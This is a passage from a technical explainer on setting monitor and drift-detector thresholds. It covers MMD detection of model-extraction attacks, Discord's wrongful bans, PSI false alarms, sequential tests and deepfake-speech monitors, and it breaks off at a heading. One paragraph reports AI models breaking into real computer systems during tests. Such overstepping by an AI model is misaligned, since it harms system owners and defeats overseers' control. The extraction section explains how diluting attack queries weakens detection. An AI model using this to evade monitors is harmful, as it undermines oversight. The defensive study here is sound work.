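Counting flags works only if the monitor can recognise at least some harmful conversations individually. In model extraction, an attacker sends a chatbot many queries and uses the answers to train a copy. The queries may be ordinary questions about medicine or sentences from an encyclopedia. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports tests of two older detectors on individual extraction queries. One had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and the other 0.70.

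They therefore compared a whole window of 1,500 queries with past benign traffic. A language model first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings lie close together. The detector then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two sets of inputs differ as groups. It uses a similarity *k* that fades with distance, like the one for log records, averaged over four widths so that less depends on any one of them:

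MMD² = average *k* within the reference set + average *k* within the window − 2 · average *k* between the two

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel, apart from random variation. In a simple example, two queries have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 if they don't. Past traffic is half cooking and half programming, while the new window is 60% cooking and 40% programming. The average similarity is 0.50 within the reference set, 0.52 within the window and 0.50 between them, so MMD² is 0.02, even though every query in the window is ordinary and only the mixture has changed.

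Liu and colleagues set the threshold by applying the quantile rule to windows. They repeatedly drew two batches of benign queries, computed MMD² between them, and took the 95th percentile of the results. This threshold should flag about 5% of benign windows, but in the tests it flagged only 0.3%, probably because the detector averages each new window's comparisons with 20 reference batches, whereas each calibration score comes from a single comparison. Averaging makes the new scores vary roughly half as much, so fewer of them reach the threshold.

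Six other methods, adapted to the same windows, had false-alarm rates of 7% to 17%. For a service with 1.5 million queries a day, or 1,000 windows, MMD would raise three false alarms a day, and the other methods would each raise 70 or more. MMD caught every window that consisted entirely of attack queries, 94% of windows in which one query in ten was an attack, and 59% of those with one in twenty. Mahalanobis distance caught 71% of the last group, but it also flagged 14% of benign windows.

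Detection falls quickly as attack queries make up a smaller share of the window, because MMD² is proportional to the square of that share. Halving the share from 10% to 5% leaves a quarter of the signal. Random variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to window size, so catching an attack half as concentrated takes a window about four times as large. With windows of 100 queries, Liu and colleagues caught 1% of those in which 5% of queries were attacks. But an account that sends 20 queries a day needs 75 days to fill a window of 1,500. Pooling many accounts fills the window faster but dilutes any attacker's queries.

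The same square explains what happened when the researchers put attack queries into the supposedly benign reference data:

| Attack queries in reference data | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

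The score depends on how much the share of attack queries in a window differs from the share in the reference data, in either direction. If 5% of the reference data is attack queries, the detector flags a clean window about as often as it flagged a window with 5% attack queries when the reference data was clean. A window that also has 5% attack queries scores as normal.

The 0.3% is probably optimistic for a live service. It is based on about 2,100 benign windows that the researchers drew repeatedly from limited pools of queries, and most pools came from a single public dataset, such as film reviews. The reference queries came from the same dataset as the benign test queries, so the tests included no harmless changes in traffic. MMD detects changes in the mixture of queries, so a popular new app that supplied 10% of the traffic might be as detectable as the attackers were. An alert also covers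 1,500 queries and doesn't identify which of them caused it. It is a reason to review the accounts that sent those queries, but it is much too little evidence for punishing any of them.

### When a flag became a ban

Discord checks uploaded images by comparing them with known harmful material. A high score means that an image resembles this material, so even a common picture can score high. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* lists spreadsheets, chessboards and images from games among the harmless uploads that the system flagged in 2026. The details of Discord's similarity measure aren't public, but if it gives much weight to overall layout, it will rate different grids as similar.

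In a statement quoted by Windows Central, Discord acknowledged that similarity matching can produce false positives. It said that a staff member always reviews flagged content before the company acts, and that the system should only pause the user's uploads in the meantime. A bug made the system ban the account instead, without waiting for the review, and stopped it from lifting the ban after a reviewer had cleared the image.

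Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, apologised in July in a post that appears in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. He said the bug had wrongly banned about 200 users over grid-like images during one weekend, and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images. Discord has since restored all the accounts. The chessboards attracted the attention, but grid-like images, chessboards included, accounted for only about 2% of the bans.

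These numbers suggest roughly 150 wrongful bans a day. Discord hasn't said how many images it checks, but if users uploaded 100 million harmless ones a day, the monitor would have wrongly flagged about one in 670,000. Hardly any detector in the literature comes near that rate, and it would be excellent for choosing images for staff to review. The threshold may well have been reasonable for triggering a short pause in uploads, but the bug made it trigger bans, which are far more serious.

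### A threshold for each consequence

A silent flag uses some computing and storage and reduces privacy somewhat, since Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation. Its threshold can therefore be low, as long as something else sorts the flags before they reach a person. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of Anthropic's internal records for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A simple first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which were more than any team of people could have read. Almost all of the flags could be wrong without harming anyone. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

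When flagged inputs go to human reviewers, the cost rule gives the threshold, and the 7% precision in the Claude example could be acceptable. Grouping flags by account lets the same reviewers handle the additional flags that a lower threshold produces.

An automatic ban needs a far higher one. If the system can pause an account while someone checks, banning it immediately saves only the cost of the review. Write *c* for that cost, *W* for the cost of a wrongful ban and *q* for the probability that the flag is correct. Skipping the review makes sense only when (1 − *q*)*W* is less than *c*, or

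*q* > 1 − *c*/*W*

If a review costs $5 and a wrongful ban costs $1,000, a flag must be at least 99.5% likely to be correct to justify a ban without review. If one input in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 78% of those, reaching 99.5% precision requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 255,000. Self-assessment's published rate of 1% is about 2,500 times too high. A system also can't reach 99.5% just by waiting for several flags on one account, because a monitor that mistakes a customer's work for harmful activity will do so repeatedly.

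The threshold for temporarily pausing an account should be between the thresholds for reviewing it and banning it. Exactly where depends on how quickly reviewers respond, because a wrongful pause is a nuisance if it lasts ten minutes but may drive away a business's customers if it lasts three days. If a surge of alerts lengthens the review queue, the company should raise the threshold for pausing accounts, even if it leaves the threshold for flagging them unchanged.

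A company also needs to check that each flag has the intended consequence. If Discord had compared its banned accounts with its reviewers' decisions each day, it would probably have found the bug in May.

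## Drift detectors that raise alarms when nothing has changed

A drift detector compares a batch of inputs, such as one day's traffic, with reference data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. The alarm applies to the whole batch, as in the window test for model extraction, and it can lead a team to retrain a model that was working well. Inputs vary from day to day even when users behave as before, so the threshold has to allow for that variation. The usual threshold for one of the most popular detectors fails to do so, at least for small batches.

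### Comparing a day with the past

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current borrowers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The calculation sorts inputs into bins and compares each bin's share of the new batch, *p*, with its share of the reference data, *q*:

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) · log(p_i / q_i)

The logarithm is natural. A bin whose share hasn't changed adds nothing, and a change in either direction adds a positive amount. Here is an example with chatbot messages sorted by length:

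| Length | Reference | Monday | Added to PSI | Tuesday | Added to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 30% | 0.102 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 0.008 | 35% | 0.008 |
| Long | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.041 | 100% | 0.194 |

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and usual thresholds of the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book on credit scoring. A PSI below 0.10 calls for no action, a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for further investigation, and a higher PSI may mean that the bank has to rebuild its model. Some engineers use a single threshold of 0.2 instead. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people apply these rules without considering how often they cause false alarms or misses.

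The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test instead compares cumulative shares and uses the largest gap between them. In the example, 80% of reference messages are short or medium, compared with 65% of Tuesday's, a gap of 15 points. The gap for short messages alone is 20 points, so the test uses that one. The test usually works on individual values, without bins, and converts the gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both samples come from the same distribution.

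With a large reference set and a batch of *n* inputs, a gap of about 1.36/√*n* corresponds to a p-value of 5%. That is 19 percentage points for 50 inputs and 4 for 1,000. The KS threshold therefore shrinks as batches grow, while the usual PSI thresholds stay the same.

### Thirty days without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset of about 30,000 people, with 14 features such as age. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. The table shows the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five runs:

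| Detector | 50 inputs a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Least-squares density difference (LSDD) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

MMD is the statistic used in the model-extraction test. LSDD estimates the difference between two probability densities. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish the day's inputs from the reference data, and here it raised an alarm if the classifier's AUROC reached 0.6.

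Singh also tested real drift with 200 inputs a day, gradually raising everyone's age over ten days. When the increase reached 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of those days and PSI on 84%. For an increase of five years, the figures were 30% and 40%. MMD never raised an alarm for any of the four increases tested, so its low false-alarm count is not a reason to choose it at those settings.

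### Sampling noise and sparse bins

Random sampling explains some of PSI's false alarms. When nothing has changed, PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by 1/*n* + 1/*m*, where *n* is the number of new inputs and *m* is the size of the reference set. The distribution's mean equals its degrees of freedom, which is one fewer than the number of bins. Singh used ten bins and a reference set large enough that 1/*m* is negligible, so PSI should average about 9/*n*. With 50 inputs a day, that is 0.18, just below the alarm threshold.

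| Inputs per day | Average PSI without drift | Chance that one feature exceeds 0.2 | Predicted alarm days in 30 | Singh's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.18 | 35% | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.8% | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.0008% | 0.003 | 1.6 |

The predictions assume that an alarm on any of the 14 features counts and that the features are independent. The first assumption is probably right, because a shift in age alone triggered alarms in the drift tests. If the features are correlated, the predictions should be lower, which would make the mismatch worse.

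Sampling noise alone can explain the result at 50 inputs, but not the other results. To produce alarms on 29 days with 100 inputs, the average feature would have to exceed 0.2 about 22% of the time instead of 1.8%.

Error in the chi-square approximation explains part of Singh's result. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a single feature with ten equally likely bins and a threshold of 0.25. With no shift, PSI reached the threshold in 23.6% of batches of 50, where the approximation predicts 18.7%, and in 0.86% of batches of 100, where it predicts 0.30%. The approximation underestimates false alarms by a factor of about three for batches of 100, but it would have to underestimate them by a factor of twelve to account for all of Singh's result.

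Sparse bins may explain the rest. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, advise using the approximation only if every bin has an expected count of at least five, and preferably ten. They also note that PSI is undefined when a bin in the new batch is empty, because the logarithm of zero doesn't exist. Software has to work around this. Several of Singh's features are categorical, and categories often include rare values that don't divide neatly into ten equal bins.

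A category that makes up 2% of the reference data will be missing from 13% of batches of 100 inputs. If the software replaces the zero with 0.0001, the missing category adds 0.105 to PSI, more than half the threshold. A missing category with a 4% share would add 0.24 and trigger an alarm by itself. The expected count of the 2% category reaches five at 250 inputs a day, close to where Singh's false alarms stopped (0.4 days of alarms at 250 inputs a day and none from 300). That fits the explanation that empty bins caused the alarms but doesn't prove it, since Singh doesn't report which features triggered them or how the code treated empty bins.

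An engineer can merge rare categories, or replace the chi-square approximation with a permutation test, the shuffling method described earlier for batches of images. Karasan and Hekimoğlu also suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to PSI but compares each distribution with the average of the two. That average is above zero in any bin where either sample has an input. In their simulations with 200 inputs in each sample, the divergence had a false alarm rate slightly below the intended 5%, compared with 6.1% for PSI. But it detected 27% of real shifts, while PSI detected 32%.

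### A correction that changed nothing

Singh's results for the other detectors are harder to trust. Running 14 tests a day makes a false alarm more likely than running one, so a Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For a total of 5%, each test should use 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The preprint gives the result as about 0.007, which would be correct for seven features. Singh also writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the numbers in the tables are the same with and without it for all three detectors at all ten batch sizes.

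The "uncorrected" alarms are also much too rare. Across all batch sizes and runs, the KS test raised alarms on 11 of 1,500 simulated days. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should have raised alarms on about 770 days, and even corrected tests on about 73. The features with few distinct values may explain the low count, because the usual critical values make the KS test raise too few alarms when many inputs are tied.

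The software may have already corrected the KS test by default. Singh lists two drift-detection libraries, alibi-detect and evidently, but not the settings used, so this is unverified. It also wouldn't fully explain the tables, because the two sets of results should still have differed if Singh's correction was applied on top of a default one.

MMD and LSDD each combine all the features into one test per day, so neither needs a correction for multiple tests. At a 5% level, each should have raised about 75 alarms in 1,500 days, but they raised 9 and 17. Singh calculated their p-values from 100 random shuffles, so at any threshold below 0.01, a batch probably had to look more unusual than all 100 shuffled versions to trigger an alarm. That would happen by chance on about 15 days, so both sets of results look as if they came from the stricter threshold.

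The warning about PSI and small batches still holds despite these problems, because Potgieter and colleagues independently found the same weakness. The preprint doesn't show how many false alarms a Bonferroni correction prevents or how much it reduces detection.

### A threshold that fits the batch

The simplest remedy for PSI is to let the threshold depend on the batch. As *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains, the right critical value falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of groups. With ten bins, the chi-square approximation gives these thresholds for a 5% chance of a false alarm each day:

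| Inputs per day | Threshold, one feature | Threshold, 14 features with Bonferroni |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.085 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000017 | 0.000025 |

With a million inputs a day, as in the last row, a change of 0.05 percentage points in each of ten equal bins would usually trigger an alarm. Real traffic routinely changes by more than that. The alarms would be statistically correct, since the distribution did change, but useless to the team.

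Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the change exceeds a stated tolerance, which a team might set at two percentage points per bin. Their statistic is the sum of (p_i − q_i)²/q_i, which is close to PSI when the changes are small. They set the threshold so that even the worst shift within the tolerance rarely triggers an alarm. With ten equal bins, 10,000 inputs and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 0.048, compared with 0.0017 when no shift is tolerated. As batches grow, it approaches 0.04 instead of zero.

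A tolerance also gives a clearer reason for choosing one threshold over another. Potgieter and colleagues criticize the fixed threshold of 0.25 because, with 500 inputs, it almost never triggers an alarm for a shift whose true PSI is 0.1. That is a fault only if a shift of 0.1 should trigger one. No tolerance of this kind can protect against rare attacks, since a campaign that makes up 1% of a service's traffic would move every bin by less than the allowed two points.

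### Why daily tests accumulate false alarms

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. Correcting for the number of features doesn't stop false alarms from accumulating over time, because it only limits the rate for a single day.

A team could instead divide a total false-alarm probability of 5% among all future days. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) considers a schedule that gives day *i* a share of 6/(π²*i*²), because these shares never add up to more than one, however long the monitoring lasts. After a year, the false-alarm probability allowed for a single day is about one in 4.4 million, so a change that begins then must be far more extreme to trigger an alarm than one that begins on the first day.

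Pooling all the data collected so far makes each test more powerful, but testing the pooled data repeatedly causes false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated coin tosses with a 60% chance of heads and computed a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they computed it once, but when they recomputed it as the tosses accumulated, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the sequences.

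Sequential tests remain valid however often a team checks them. Many of them measure evidence as the wealth of an imaginary bettor, who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bettor's average wealth stays at $1. The chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1%, because if more than one bettor in 100 reached $100 and stopped there, the average would exceed $1. This result is called Ville's inequality. If a team sets its alarm at $100 and nothing changes, the alarm therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off.

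In *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), the bettor bets on conformal p-values, which are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. One bet multiplies the bettor's money by 1.5 − *p*, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. Thirteen inputs in a row with p-values of 0.05 would turn $1 into $125 and raise an alarm. The bettor can also bet on high p-values, and the method shifts money between the bets according to past results.

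Bettors tend to lose money during long quiet periods and have to win it back after a real change. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by adding a new bettor with $1 at every input and raising an alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches a limit *c*. Its guarantee is weaker: false alarms come at least *c* inputs apart on average. Prinster and colleagues use *c* = 20,000 in one of their comparisons. At that limit, a team that tests 500 inputs a day would wait at least 40 days on average for a false alarm, but a service that tests a million a day could get 50 a day.

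### Warning only when the model gets worse

Even a perfect test for drift would raise alarms about harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the model's risk has risen. Risk is the average of whatever loss the team chooses, such as the share of wrong predictions. Their method has three steps:

1. Before deployment, the team measures the model's error rate on labelled examples and calculates an upper confidence bound for it.
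2. As labels for new inputs arrive, the method updates a lower confidence bound for the error rate in use. This bound is valid at every check, like the betting tests.
3. It issues a warning when the lower bound exceeds the earlier upper bound by more than a tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. This limit holds even if the inputs keep drifting, as long as they are independent, the loss has a fixed maximum, and the team uses a bound designed for changing averages.

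Suppose the model had a 10% error rate on 1,000 labelled examples, with an upper bound of 12.5%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The method warns when the lower bound on the error rate after deployment passes 17.5%. If the true error rate rises to 25%, even a single ordinary test would need about 130 labels to have an even chance of detecting the rise, and a bound that stays valid at every check needs more. If the rate rises to 17%, the rise exceeds the tolerance, but the method will almost certainly never warn, however many labels arrive. Labelling more examples before deployment would narrow the gap between 15%, where the tolerance is reached, and the 17.5% threshold.

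In these experiments, how a shift looked was a poor guide to how much harm it did. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images that were blurred, shifted sideways or covered with a zigzag line. They allowed the error rate to rise by 10 percentage points. Only the shifted digits consistently triggered warnings, though a person would probably find them the easiest to read. In a second experiment, they added fog to small photographs, and the model gave a set of possible labels for each one. They allowed a 5-point drop in how often the set contained the right answer. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently caused a larger drop. A detector that compared pixels might have raised an alarm at all three levels.

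The method needs correct labels, although they can arrive late and cover only some of the inputs. The labelled inputs should be a random sample, not just those that triggered an alert. If no labels become available, the team has to estimate them. Prinster and colleagues note that later researchers have tried this.

The basic version can also react slowly, because it tracks the average error rate since deployment. If the rate in the example stays at 10% for 10,000 labelled inputs and then jumps to 30%, the average passes 17.5% only after another 6,000 labelled inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that solves this by starting a new test at every input. However, it gives only the weaker guarantee about the average time between false alarms, and it needs much more computation as the number of tests grows.

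### Adapting to mild shifts

WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, defines benign change differently. Its example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults come to the hospital, the inputs change, but the model has seen many such patients and should still work. If a new microbe makes children severely ill, the same inputs lead to different outcomes and the model's predictions become wrong.

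The system runs two betting tests. One uses only the inputs and scores each by its distance from its nearest neighbours. The main test also uses labels and scores each input by how far the prediction was from the correct answer. When the input test finds a shift, the system starts reweighting the main test's calibration data to match the new mixture of inputs, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that receives more program code. The weights come from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones.

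If only the mixture has changed and the weights are right, the main test's p-values remain evenly spread and the bettor wins nothing. The results of the two tests together suggest what happened:

| Input test | Main test | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds a shift | No alarm | A mild change in the inputs, which the weights correct |
| Finds a shift | Alarm | Inputs too different from the calibration data for reweighting |
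| Finds nothing | Alarm | The same inputs now lead to different answers |

In a test on data from a survey of Americans' medical expenses, the researchers changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 inputs. The model predicted a range for each person that should have contained the true value 90% of the time, and the ranges contained it more often after the change than before. The ordinary betting test raised an alarm because it reacts to any change, including an improvement. WATCH narrowed the ranges and raised no alarm.

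They also brightened small photographs. With mild brightening and more than half the images left clean, the ordinary test quickly raised an alarm and WATCH raised none. WATCH still raised no alarm at the medium level with 40% of images clean, but it raised one at the highest level with 30% clean. These results come from only five runs. Whether WATCH should have raised an alarm at the medium level depends on how many more mistakes the classifier made there.

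Prinster and colleagues then compared how many inputs each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relationship between inputs and answers. In the first two columns of results, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is 1%. In the last two, both methods use restarts and allow an average of one false alarm per 20,000 inputs.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarts |
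| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, WATCH was more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Restarts remove most of that advantage, and on the bicycle data there is no real difference. Much of the delay in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method probably came from diluting new errors in a long average. Their method also reacts only if the risk rises, whereas WATCH can in principle raise an alarm when predictions unexpectedly improve.

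The false-alarm guarantee for WATCH assumes that the weights are exactly right. In practice a classifier estimates them, so a poor classifier alone may trigger an alarm. The main test also needs a label, meaning the correct answer, for every input it uses. A hospital may learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a chatbot operator would have to pay reviewers for each label. Without labels, only the input test is available, and it can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

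### Tracking 189 language-model endpoints

When labels don't exist, a team can at least require a change to be both large and unusual before raising an alarm. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used such a rule in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* to find out whether companies had changed their language models without telling customers. They monitored 189 endpoints (online addresses where a company serves a particular model) at ten providers for more than four months.

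Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because requests run on different hardware and alongside other users' requests. The researchers therefore compared the averages of two neighbouring windows of 24 samples:

S = average over tokens of | mean log probability in one window − mean in the next |

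They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean for that endpoint, calculated over 100 samples. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. Three hypothetical endpoints show why the rule has two parts:

| Usual mean of *S* | Usual standard deviation | New *S* | Standard deviations above the mean | Reported? |
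| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 18 | No, too small |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | No, normal for this endpoint |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 22 | Yes |

Without the minimum of 1.0, very stable endpoints would trigger alarms over trivial changes. In laboratory tests, the same statistic could detect a single step of additional training. Without the second condition, noisy endpoints would trigger alarms constantly.

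Twelve standard deviations is less excessive than it seems, because the endpoints were observed for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 per hourly check would have produced about 375 false reports. The rule produced 37 reports in total, on 29 endpoints. If *S* followed a bell curve, a deviation that large would practically never occur by chance, but nobody has shown that *S* does. For a distribution of unknown shape, the mean and standard deviation only guarantee a rate below one in 145. The rule is therefore a cautious guess and lacks the kind of proof that supports the betting tests.

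Nobody knows how many of the 37 reports were correct, or how many changes the rule missed. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the reported changes was probably harmless. The text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text.

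A team could apply the same idea to PSI by requiring a value four standard deviations above the mean expected when nothing has changed. With ten bins and 50 inputs a day, that mean is about 0.18 and the standard deviation is about 0.085, so the threshold would be 0.52. With a million inputs a day, trivial changes would meet that condition, and a fixed minimum such as 0.1 would keep them from raising alarms. Measuring each feature's past variation would also account for sparse bins and weekly cycles, which the chi-square formula ignores.

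Chauvin and colleagues' statistic compares each window only with the one before it, so it can miss gradual change. If an endpoint's log probabilities moved by 0.05 a day in the same direction, *S* would stay near 0.05 and never trigger a report, even though the typical probability would change by a factor of about 150 over a hundred days.

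## Reference data that ages or updates itself

When a drift test shows that traffic has changed, the team still has to decide what to do with its reference data. Keeping the old data causes false alarms on harmless changes, but keeping only recent data loses rare harmless examples. Some detectors update the data themselves, which saves labelling but can preserve the detectors' mistakes.

### Ten years of network traffic

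In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) measured how frozen reference data age. Their traffic came from 348 honeypots at Kyoto University and ran from November 2006 to December 2015. A honeypot is a decoy computer that requests no connections, so almost everything it receives is unsolicited and counts as an attack. Another machine, which handled mail and address lookups for one domain, supplied the normal traffic.

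They trained eleven detectors on normal records from 2006–2010, then tested them on other records from those years and from two later periods. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors.

| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep SVDD, a neural network | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
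| Small language model | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Autoencoder, a neural network | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

In the last period, the best of the eleven detectors scored 0.50, which is chance. The isolation forest scored 0.27, so it tended to rank attacks as more normal than the normal traffic, as some log and image detectors also did with their anomalies. Dragoi and colleagues found that normal traffic in 2014–2015 differed greatly from normal traffic in the training years, while attacks had come to resemble the old normal traffic. One likely cause is that address lookups rose from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

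Training a classifier on labelled attacks from the early years didn't help either. Its AUROC was 0.998 in 2006–2010 and 0.986 in 2011–2013, but fell to 0.39 in 2014–2015.

The decline in the middle period is less certain. The main results use connection lengths and byte counts sorted into bins. Without the bins, the isolation forest scored 0.94 in the first period and 0.95 in the second, and the autoencoder fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. The reference data therefore stayed useful for these two detectors for years, but their scores dropped abruptly in 2014–2015, to 0.33 and 0.31 respectively.

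In this benchmark, a change on one machine could alter most of the normal traffic, so reference data from a network with thousands of users might age differently. Dragoi and colleagues also examined several collections of system logs and found no clear shift over time. A team therefore can't use this benchmark to determine when its own reference data will be out of date.

### Updating with a few labels

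Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, built a system called OWAD that updates a detector when normal behaviour shifts. It works in four steps:

1. It replaces each score with its rank among past normal inputs, much like a conformal p-value.
2. It compares the ranks of old and new inputs with a permutation test.
3. If they differ, it looks for the smallest set of new inputs that, together with old ones that still fit, reproduces the new distribution of ranks. People label the new inputs in this set and remove any attacks.
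4. It trains the detector on the remaining inputs, with a penalty for forgetting.

Ordinary training on new inputs tends to erase what a neural network learned before. OWAD therefore adds this penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σ Ω_i · (new θ_i − old θ_i)²

Here θ_i is one of the network's parameters, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Ω_i is large if the parameter strongly affects the output for old inputs that still fit the new distribution. Parameters that matter only for outdated inputs can therefore change freely.

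Han and colleagues tested OWAD on 214 days of supercomputer logs. They updated the detector once, with labels for at most 30% of a new sample, and counted false alarms then and at two later dates.

| Method | At the update | Next date | Date after that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 2,404 | 903 | 6,585 |
| Retraining on old and new inputs | 2,238 | 933 | 6,213 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 701 | 2,519 |

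OWAD also missed as many anomalies as the detector without an update, or slightly fewer. The published accuracy figures imply that it raised precision from about 27% to 48% at the last date. A detector updated at the first date did better at the third date than one updated at the second. Han and colleagues suggest that a larger shift is harder to correct.

They also tried OWAD at a Chinese electricity company. The table shows false alarms on three of its devices.

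| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No shift found |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The update removed more than 90% of the false alarms on devices B and C. On device A, false alarms rose more than fivefold, yet the permutation test detected no shift. This can happen because a threshold near the top of the scale depends on a small share of inputs, and a test of the whole distribution may miss a change in them, so a team should also track its false-alarm rate directly. The false-alarm counts leave out missed attacks, so they can't show whether the updates made the detector less sensitive.

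### Genuine speech that looks unfamiliar

Reference data can be a poor match for new inputs from the first day if those inputs come from different conditions. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection Under Distribution Shift*, report that new lighting, poses or backgrounds can make existing image detectors ineffective. The same problem affects detectors of deepfake speech, recordings that imitate a human voice.

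In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) added a monitor to four deepfake speech detectors. It computes each recording's Mahalanobis distances to the genuine recordings in the detector's training data and to the fakes. A recording counts as close to a group if its distance is below the 95th percentile of that group's own distances. The monitor accepts the detector's decision if the recording is close to exactly one group, and raises an alert if it is close to both or neither.

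Two detectors were trained on a 2019 benchmark and two on a newer one, ASVspoof 5. The table shows the share of recordings that triggered an alert, with each range covering two detector designs.

| Training data | New recordings, same benchmark | Other benchmark | In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 benchmark | 18–21% | 20–23% | 58–76% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 78–81% | 95–100% | 80–91% |

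A monitor trained on ASVspoof 5 sent about four in five recordings to review, even on its own benchmark. These rates combine genuine and fake recordings, so they aren't false-alarm rates. But Prokeš and colleagues found that genuine recordings had drifted too, probably because of different audio compression and recording conditions. The new recordings also came from different speakers.

The threshold probably increased the number of alerts because it was set using the detector's own training recordings rather than a separate calibration set. The distance formula also affects the alert rate. On the 2019 benchmark, one detector's rate was 9% with the ordinary covariance matrix and 21% with the adjusted version used in the main tests.

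The monitor stopped the detectors from accepting fakes without review. In one case, the share of fakes accepted fell from 59% to 0.15%, but the monitor had sent 99.7% of all recordings to review, so the drop is little evidence that it can pick out fakes.

Genuine speech can also drift without causing an alert. For 3.7% of recordings in ASVspoof 5, a detector trained on the 2019 benchmark was wrong and the monitor raised no alert. Almost all of these were genuine recordings that fell in the region of known fakes. Lowering the alert rate would not have helped those speakers.

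### How much a sliding window forgets

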